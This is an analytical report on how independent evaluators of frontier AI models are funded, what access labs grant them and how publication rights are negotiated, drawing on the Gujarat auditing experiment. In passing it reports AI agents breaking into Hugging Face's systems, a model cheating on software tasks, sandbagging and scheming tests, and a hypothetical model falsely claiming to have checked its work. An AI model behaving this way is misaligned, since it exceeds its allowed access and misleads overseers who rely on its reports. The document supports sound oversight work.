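In the fund's latest large round, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly half a million dollars each. They included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, all of which test the labs' models. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, more than 100 groups or individuals sent proposals. The fund set the themes, such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, and applicants proposed projects within them. It issued the calls in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025, which is a long wait for anyone who wants to test a current model.

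Pooled money suits tests that every lab can use. A single lab might hesitate to pay for a test that also helps its competitors, but each lab's share is small when four split the cost. The fund paid SecureBio to develop its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the test.

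The Frontier Model Forum also helped fund a laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners carry out a biological procedure. According to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, an independent board of biosafety and security experts decides whether and when to publish the results. The board could delay a finding that the public needs, but at least the companies that funded the study don't control the delay.

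The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that deal with urgent obstacles in AI safety, and it has not promised to add more money. METR alone raised about seven times the fund's original $10 million in half a year, so the labs' shared contribution now looks modest.

### A fund that grows with AI spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a much larger fund with a formula for its income. The proposal is modelled on the German inspection associations now known as TÜV. More than 20 business owners founded the first of these after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The paper also cites the energy company Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

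Under the proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set the standards they must meet and approve a range of testing methods. Assessors who work with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate would face sanctions.

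Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million. They compare these amounts to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

Under the same rule, a company that spends $150 billion in 2026 would owe $75 million, and one that spends $200 billion would owe $100 million. A single company would have to spend $142 billion for its contribution to match METR's $71 million. If four companies spent $100 billion each, the fund would receive $200 million a year, about twenty times what the AI Safety Fund started with.

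The formula has practical problems. A company that rents its computers may report little capital spending even if it trains very large models, while one that builds data centres for customers may report a lot, so the fund would need to define which spending counts. The fund's income would also fall in a downturn, just when labs might be cutting their own safety teams. In a boom, it could collect more than it can use well, because the supply of people who can test these models grows more slowly than spending on chips.

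Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They cite the Meridian Institute's management of that fund as a precedent for independent administration, but the Forum has since taken over the management, which shows how easily such an arrangement can lapse. A new fund would need a rule for replacing its administrator that doesn't hand control to the labs. It would also need a way to stop companies from leaving after a bad report, because sanctions won't deter a company that is ready to quit as long as membership is voluntary.

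Brundage has suggested either pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. A law could require either. Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. This guarantees auditors some work, but a lab that commissions its own audit can still look for a lenient auditor.

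### Labs still control access

Testers with independent funding still depend on a lab for access. In August 2026 two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR takes no money from labs, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The investigators had to agree their scope with OpenAI, and it excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, MINT Research reports, but could not trace the problem to its source.

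AVERI took no compensation for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, Brundage said. The test ran on protected hardware that hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's model from AVERI, so Google could not train the model on the questions. The partners had set out to show that this method worked, and it did. But AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and the public never saw a safety score.

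Government funding does not guarantee access to models either. The UK institute has a secure budget, but in September the White House reportedly asked labs to withhold their newest models from it. Coefficient Giving warned in its call for proposals that outside evaluators already faced serious limits on access and that tighter security would make those limits worse.

### Credits are worth money

AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts API credits from six companies, which MINT Research lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR also accepts credits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that accepting them undermines METR's claim to financial independence, because the credits are worth millions of dollars and are the main thing the labs sell.

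Gyges is right that credits are valuable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. The British government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will look for biological threats rather than test models, but its funding shows that credits can exceed a cash budget.

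There is still a good argument for accepting the credits. Without them, a tester would have to pay the lab for every query, so donors' money would go to the company being tested. With six suppliers, AVERI could also continue if one objected to its work and withdrew its credits, though testing that company's models would then cost more.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further than a ban on cash, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, a tester that takes credits should be able to keep working if the credits stop. One way to ensure this is to have a donor pay for computing. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

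### A few funders and a small field

Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, Epoch AI and AVERI. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, the American research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if it was not, a change of priorities at one funder could leave several testers short of money at once.

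This funder also has connections to Anthropic, one of the labs. According to Gyges, its main donors are investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Stan writes that the next wave of money for AI safety depended on AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic did so in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If donors' wealth rises with the value of the labs, testers will have the most money when the labs are doing well. That makes the whole field depend on the industry's success, though it doesn't give a donor any say over a particular finding.

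Some officials worry about evaluators' personal ties as much as their funding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people in the White House and at AI companies consider existing evaluators too close to the top labs. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

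AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. This explains the ties, but a reader still can't tell whether a friendship softened a report. Testers can deal with the clearest cases by keeping staff off assessments of companies where a partner or close friend works. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would be a small expense for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments.

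## Checking whether the payer has influenced the findings

A finding can be true or false whether a lab or a donor paid for the test. Readers usually see only the published report, not the contract or emails behind it. The payer's influence can still show in the report, though some kinds are much easier to spot than others.

### What money can change

The payer can affect the result before testing starts by choosing what the tester examines. If the report describes both what was tested and what the product can do, a reader can catch this by comparing the two. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state which risk they are testing for and whether they are considering a typical user or a malicious one.

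A tester worried about the next contract may also search less thoroughly, so a reader needs to know the tester's hours, number of attempts and methods. METR (2026) reports some of this for its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

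Two testers can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how serious it was. The lab would rather see a finding graded "moderate" than "severe", and a tester can lower the grade without changing any data. Readers can check the grade only if the tester publishes the grading criteria and some graded examples.

Wording is easier to check, because the summary should match the numbers. A comparison such as "no riskier than the previous model" is reassuring only if the previous model was safe. A lab can also influence the wording without paying. METR tested Mythos 5.1 unpaid and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. A reader who sees only that text can't tell what Anthropic changed.

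Unpublished findings are the hardest to detect. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even rigorous evaluations misleading. A reader may notice a gap if the tester announced the work beforehand or keeps a public list of its tests. The list in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a note that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". The entry gives no reason, but readers know that something is missing. Testers can also refuse contracts that would let a lab suppress results. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it has done this.

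### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment changes findings comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all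 the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
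- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To check how honest audits were under the old system, Duflo and colleagues also back-checked some of the plants still using it, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

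Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them, so the difference can't come only from the new system attracting more honest firms.

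The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, an auditor known to be lenient would still get hired again if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

### Evidence from finance

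Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the evidence there is weaker because nobody assigned the payer at random. The most direct comparisons come from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex debt products judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The size of the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

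Bazerman and colleagues suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, hiring honest people isn't enough to ensure impartial findings.

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The act put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body and limited the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but that reform wasn't adopted. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Finance therefore offers good evidence that the problem exists, but very little about how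 to fix it.

### What would work for AI

Back-checks would transfer well to AI testing. A second tester could rerun a random fifth of the prompts on the same version of the model, which should cost less than sending engineers back to a factory. The lab would have to keep that version available, and the first tester would have to record the exact settings. METR believes that even the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats on a task.

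Central payment could also work, for example through Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund testers, because labs now pick their own. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test a model for biological misuse, and choosing at random from two or three changes little.

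Paying for accuracy would work only for some findings. Soot from a chimney can be measured, so an auditor's reading is right or wrong, whereas no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. A fund could reward a tester whose jailbreak another team can reproduce, but it couldn't fairly reward the "right" severity grade.

The Gujarat plants also had to take part, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Most AI testing is still voluntary, so a lab that dislikes its assigned tester can deny it access.

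### Direct evidence from AI

No one has yet run an experiment like the Gujarat one on AI testing. The existing evidence is about particular reports, and most of it concerns the lab's control over information rather than its money.

METR, which takes no money from labs, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

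METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was unpaid, but a tester that Anthropic paid might have written the same thing, so this one case can't show how payment would have affected the findings.

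### Several reports on one model

Another approach is to compare what testers with different funding found in the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June 2026, is a good candidate because many outsiders tested it.

METR, which is funded by donors, found that the model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR did not think the model's abilities in software and research went significantly beyond those of other leading models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's biology knowledge tests. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

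Apollo Research looked for scheming and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk than in its comparison models. The taxpayer-funded UK institute tested the model's alignment and how easily others could monitor it. OpenAI published both organisations' results in its own system card. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

SecureBio's and FAR.AI's results for OpenAI don't show whether money influenced the findings, because the two organisations tested different things. SecureBio counted refusals of high-risk prompts, while FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak. The results don't conflict, since a model that fails to refuse a third of dangerous prompts can still resist every universal jailbreak. SecureBio's refusal figure looks like the worst result for OpenAI and FAR.AI's result looks like the best, even though FAR.AI caps its income from AI developers at 10% of its revenue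 and SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs.

The testers also had different access. METR and SecureBio both received a version of the model without even its trained refusals, while FAR.AI tested whether the safeguards could be bypassed. Testers with different funders would have to run the same test on the same version with the same access to isolate the effect of money. In Gujarat, for example, the back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. SecureBio's online summary doesn't mention funding, so a reader would have to check the full technical report.

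Comparing reports is still useful for checking wording. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said only that it didn't believe the model reached "Critical", the level above. A quick reader might think METR had confirmed OpenAI's rating, but METR's claim was weaker.

### The standards testers have adopted

Many testers now follow AEF-1, a standard with a checklist of the conditions under which outside evaluations should run. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

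Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the main rules on conflicts of interest and criticises them at length. Under these rules, the lab must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the lab or a direct competitor.

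The word "simultaneously" leaves out someone who left the lab last month or has a job offer from it. During METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman found the talks in METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar period.

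Another gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly ban a competitor of the AI developer from controlling the assessor. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

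A disclosure form cannot remove a tester's fear of losing access next time, and the AI Evaluator Forum seems to recognise this. Its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control, and that labs redact only temporarily and for a short list of reasons, such as customers' privacy and security.

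SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard:

- **Money:** It asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes nothing from others. It promises to disclose which in every public report and, like OpenAI, rules out pay that depends on the results.
- **Analysis:** It chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and writing of its public reports. If it had too little access to judge something, it says so.
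- **Redaction:** Labs see the report early and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio goes further than the standard in some ways. It publishes its own report or statement beside the lab's where disclosure is appropriate, so the lab can't quote its findings out of context. It also keeps some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions that others have seen, SecureBio has reason to suspect that those questions leaked into the model's training. This guards against a lab preparing its model for the test, which no rule about the tester's income would prevent.

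In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stricter conditions for auditors who verify a lab's safety claims. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Anyone moving from a lab to an auditor, or from an auditor to a lab, would have to wait before starting, which would close the gap over recent jobs. Standard terms of engagement would stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the lab prefers, and labs could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

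The Gujarat evidence suggests that such rules will achieve little unless someone also changes who pays the auditors and has their work checked. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit a plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, yet false reports were still common. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created. Such a body could carry out back-checks.

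### Questions to ask of a published test

A reader can put the same few questions to any report. The answers below are for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Question | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The report doesn't say. METR's general policy excludes money from labs, but it accepts free use of their models. |
| Who chose the question? | METR used its own set of software tasks. It explains why it concentrated on capability rather than alignment. |
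| What access did the testers have? | OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning. |
| How hard did they look? | METR names the tasks but gives no hours or staff numbers. |
| Could someone else grade the same data differently? | Yes. The time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR discards those attempts and over 270 if cheating counts as success. |
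| What do the conclusions rest on? | METR's view that the model isn't far ahead of others rests on scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. |
| Who could change or block the text? | OpenAI had to approve it. METR says that it changed no conclusions and did not soften the tone. |
| What might be missing? | Anything that depended on non-public information and that OpenAI refused to release. |

The finding about cheating deserves the most trust, because METR saw it directly and OpenAI had no reason to want it published. The conclusion about the model's overall ability deserves less, because METR had to rely on OpenAI's numbers after its own measurement failed. METR would have needed those numbers whoever paid for the work.

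## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

Only OpenAI could have given METR those numbers. A lab also controls access to its unreleased models, the versions without safeguards, the models' reasoning and the records of their training, and it decides how long testers get with the models. It can therefore use access to reward or punish a tester it has never paid.

### Why access works as payment

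Access lets a tester publish results that hardly anyone else can produce, and good results help it attract donors and staff. The lab can give partial access, such as the model without its reasoning, or ten days instead of thirty. If a tester got slightly less access the next time, few outsiders would notice.

METR takes no money from labs, but wanting to keep its access has affected its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four labs, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with such companies. Each company could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR also contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

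METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but a tester with no relationship to protect might have kept investigating until it could prove the claim or drop it. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR chose to describe them.

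Access also restricts what testers can say in public. METR (2026) tells its staff not to base comments about labs on non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are sensible, but they often prevent the outsiders who know most about a lab from answering a reporter's questions about it.

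### What each level of access can show

A tester using the public product can show that a flaw exists in what customers have today. This needs no special access, and other people can try to repeat the test. But the lab may change the product while testing is under way. The tester also can't tell from a refusal whether the model is able to do the task.

Testing a version without safeguards helps to show whether the model itself can do dangerous tasks. OpenAI let the organisations testing GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks use versions with and without safeguards. If the model without safeguards fails at a dangerous task even when testers try hard to help it, a weak safeguard matters less, but if it succeeds, the safeguards need to be tested separately.

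Testing before release can reveal a flaw while the lab still has time to fix it. But testers need to know which version they have, because only a test of the final launch candidate supports a firm claim about the product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its model o3 had received both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final launch candidates.

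A series of checkpoints can also show when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs often hide this text from users. When OpenAI's o1 was tested in 2024, Apollo couldn't see the reasoning, so it asked the model for a summary. OpenAI cautioned in the system card that it was unclear whether such summaries faithfully represented the reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations the reasoning itself, to help them find cases of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. A tester who sees only the answers can report a low score, but one who also sees the reasoning may be able to show that the low score was deliberate.

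A tester who can see internal records and talk to staff can examine the lab as well as the model, for instance by checking whether the lab monitors every internal use of a model and what employees did after an alarm. Without this access, the tester has to rely on the lab's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A review like this can find a bad argument but is unlikely to find an incident that the lab left out.

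The length of the testing period limits what a tester can do at every level of access. Two weeks may be enough to run tests that the tester has already prepared, but following up a surprising result takes longer, especially if it means asking the lab for another version of the model. Testers with secret questions may also want the lab to promise not to keep their prompts. OpenAI says it has offered this promise where testers needed it.

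### OpenAI's published contract clauses

OpenAI called the contract excerpts that it published in November 2025 illustrative, so an individual tester's contract may differ.

The tester, or "supplier", may use its work product, which would normally include test data and reports, for non-commercial research and teaching. OpenAI would need to license this use to the tester only if the contract had transferred ownership of the work product to OpenAI. A university that hopes to develop its test further should therefore check, before signing, whether the contract transfers ownership.

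The agreement defines confidential information to include anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the tester learns through the job, as well as the work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester therefore needs permission even to tell readers what conditions it worked under. The usual exceptions apply to information that was already public, that the tester already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

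The outputs of "non-public models" are confidential too. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition covers individual "versions and snapshots", so waiting for the launch helps a tester who had the final version, but not one who had an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards, which OpenAI may never release.

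Any publication or disclosure requires OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the review to those two grounds or set a deadline for a reply.

Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after a piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business because competitors don't know it. A description of OpenAI's training methods might qualify for many years. A test score alone would be harder to defend as a trade secret, though OpenAI could argue that it reveals how far its research has progressed.

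That excerpt also lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the version OpenAI has released to the public. But it refers to a "receiving party" where the other excerpts use "supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement. A tester's own contract may not include both the restrictions and these exceptions.

### An unfavourable finding under these clauses

Suppose OpenAI gives a nonprofit an early version of a model on March 1, 2027. The nonprofit finds that in 12% of long bookkeeping tasks, the model claims to have checked its work when it hasn't. OpenAI retrains the model and releases the new version on April 12. A week later, the nonprofit wants to publish its finding.

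The 12% figure comes from a version that was never public, so it is still confidential. OpenAI could approve the report, ask for changes or refuse. It could also leave the draft unanswered, since the excerpts contain no deadline.

If OpenAI refused, the nonprofit could repeat the test on the released model. It could publish the new result without approval if its contract had the exception for public versions and no overriding approval clause. If the model still made false claims in 12% of tasks, its users would find out. If the rate had fallen to 1%, the nonprofit could report the 1% but not the improvement. The public would not learn that an earlier version, which OpenAI's staff might have been using internally, had made false claims far more often.

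The nonprofit could also wait for the two years to pass, but it might not know when they began, because the period runs from the disclosure of the information and the nonprofit produced this finding itself. If the period began when OpenAI handed over the model, it would end on March 1, 2029. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times.

In the meantime, the nonprofit might not be able to explain its silence, because the contract terms are confidential and a refusal probably counts as information about OpenAI's business. A court or a law could still compel the nonprofit to disclose the finding, but it would have to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

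OpenAI has let METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish reports after reviewing them. But it's unclear from these cases how often it has refused, because a tester it refused might not be free to say so. Testers whose contracts require this kind of review should ask for a deadline after which silence counts as approval, and for the right to say publicly that the lab refused.

### How publication rights changed in 2026

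METR's NDAs for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to publish its findings, and the labs hadn't formally agreed to consider those findings when deciding whether to release the models.

The agreements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* were much better. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could still redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without a note.

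A later agreement was less generous. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto can affect a report, because the writers know about it while drafting.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to competitors (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

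One measure under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another would stop an evaluator from working inside two labs at once, which would be awkward for a small organisation with few qualified people. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the information labs want to keep secret is often relevant to safety. For example, knowing how much computing power a training run used could help a competitor copy the lab's approach, but could also help an assessor judge how quickly the models are becoming more dangerous.

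### METR's agreement with Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still require redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

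Anthropic gives evaluators access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. METR can examine that material and tell the public what it concludes, but this only works if people trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

The first assessment under the new terms, the October study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, showed how much trust that may take. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but experts outside the two organisations can't see the evidence to check.

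Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too new for an auditor's word to be enough. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't yet make standard claims about safety, and researchers haven't settled on methods. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards. This is a strong argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, though it leaves open what a lab should do with evidence that really would help an attacker.

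### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine human control, and Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR and Goodfire are studying the models' behaviour in training and their internal workings.

METR and Transluce are unpaid, but given OpenAI's policy of offering payment, readers shouldn't assume that Apollo and Goodfire are working for free.

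The table compares the terms with METR's agreement at Anthropic. A dash means only that the table has no detail on that point.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | OpenAI approves each person | – |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December | – |
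| Pay from the lab | None | – | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Grounds for redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Results on internal-only models | – | – | – | Transluce can't publish them | – |
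| Escalation of disputes | – | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee | – |
| Right to report refusals | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | – | Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions | – |

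Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, are a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts because they ban redacting a finding merely for being unfavourable. If the nonprofit with the bookkeeping result had these terms, OpenAI could not remove the 12% figure just because it was embarrassing. OpenAI could still redact confidential evidence, but the nonprofit could explain how the redaction affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

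Transluce has access to at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but its terms allow it to publish results only about released ones. It can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would learn about a serious flaw in an internal model even if the public did not. This is much better than telling only the team that built the model, but outsiders could not know whether the committee had acted.

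Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. The rule could stop Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold an inconvenient fact by declining to confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

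OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. According to Constantin, the principles that OpenAI set out for assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. A delay protects users if a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about OpenAI's management. A contract can therefore allow delays only for exploitable flaws and set a maximum delay.

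### The dispute over employee-level access

The November programme falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman pledged on September 12. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what assessors have missed. An assessor can't request a document they don't know exists, while an ordinary employee might learn about it from a chat message.

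Even Apollo can't speak freely with everyone at OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee couldn't discuss a concern with Apollo without management knowing.

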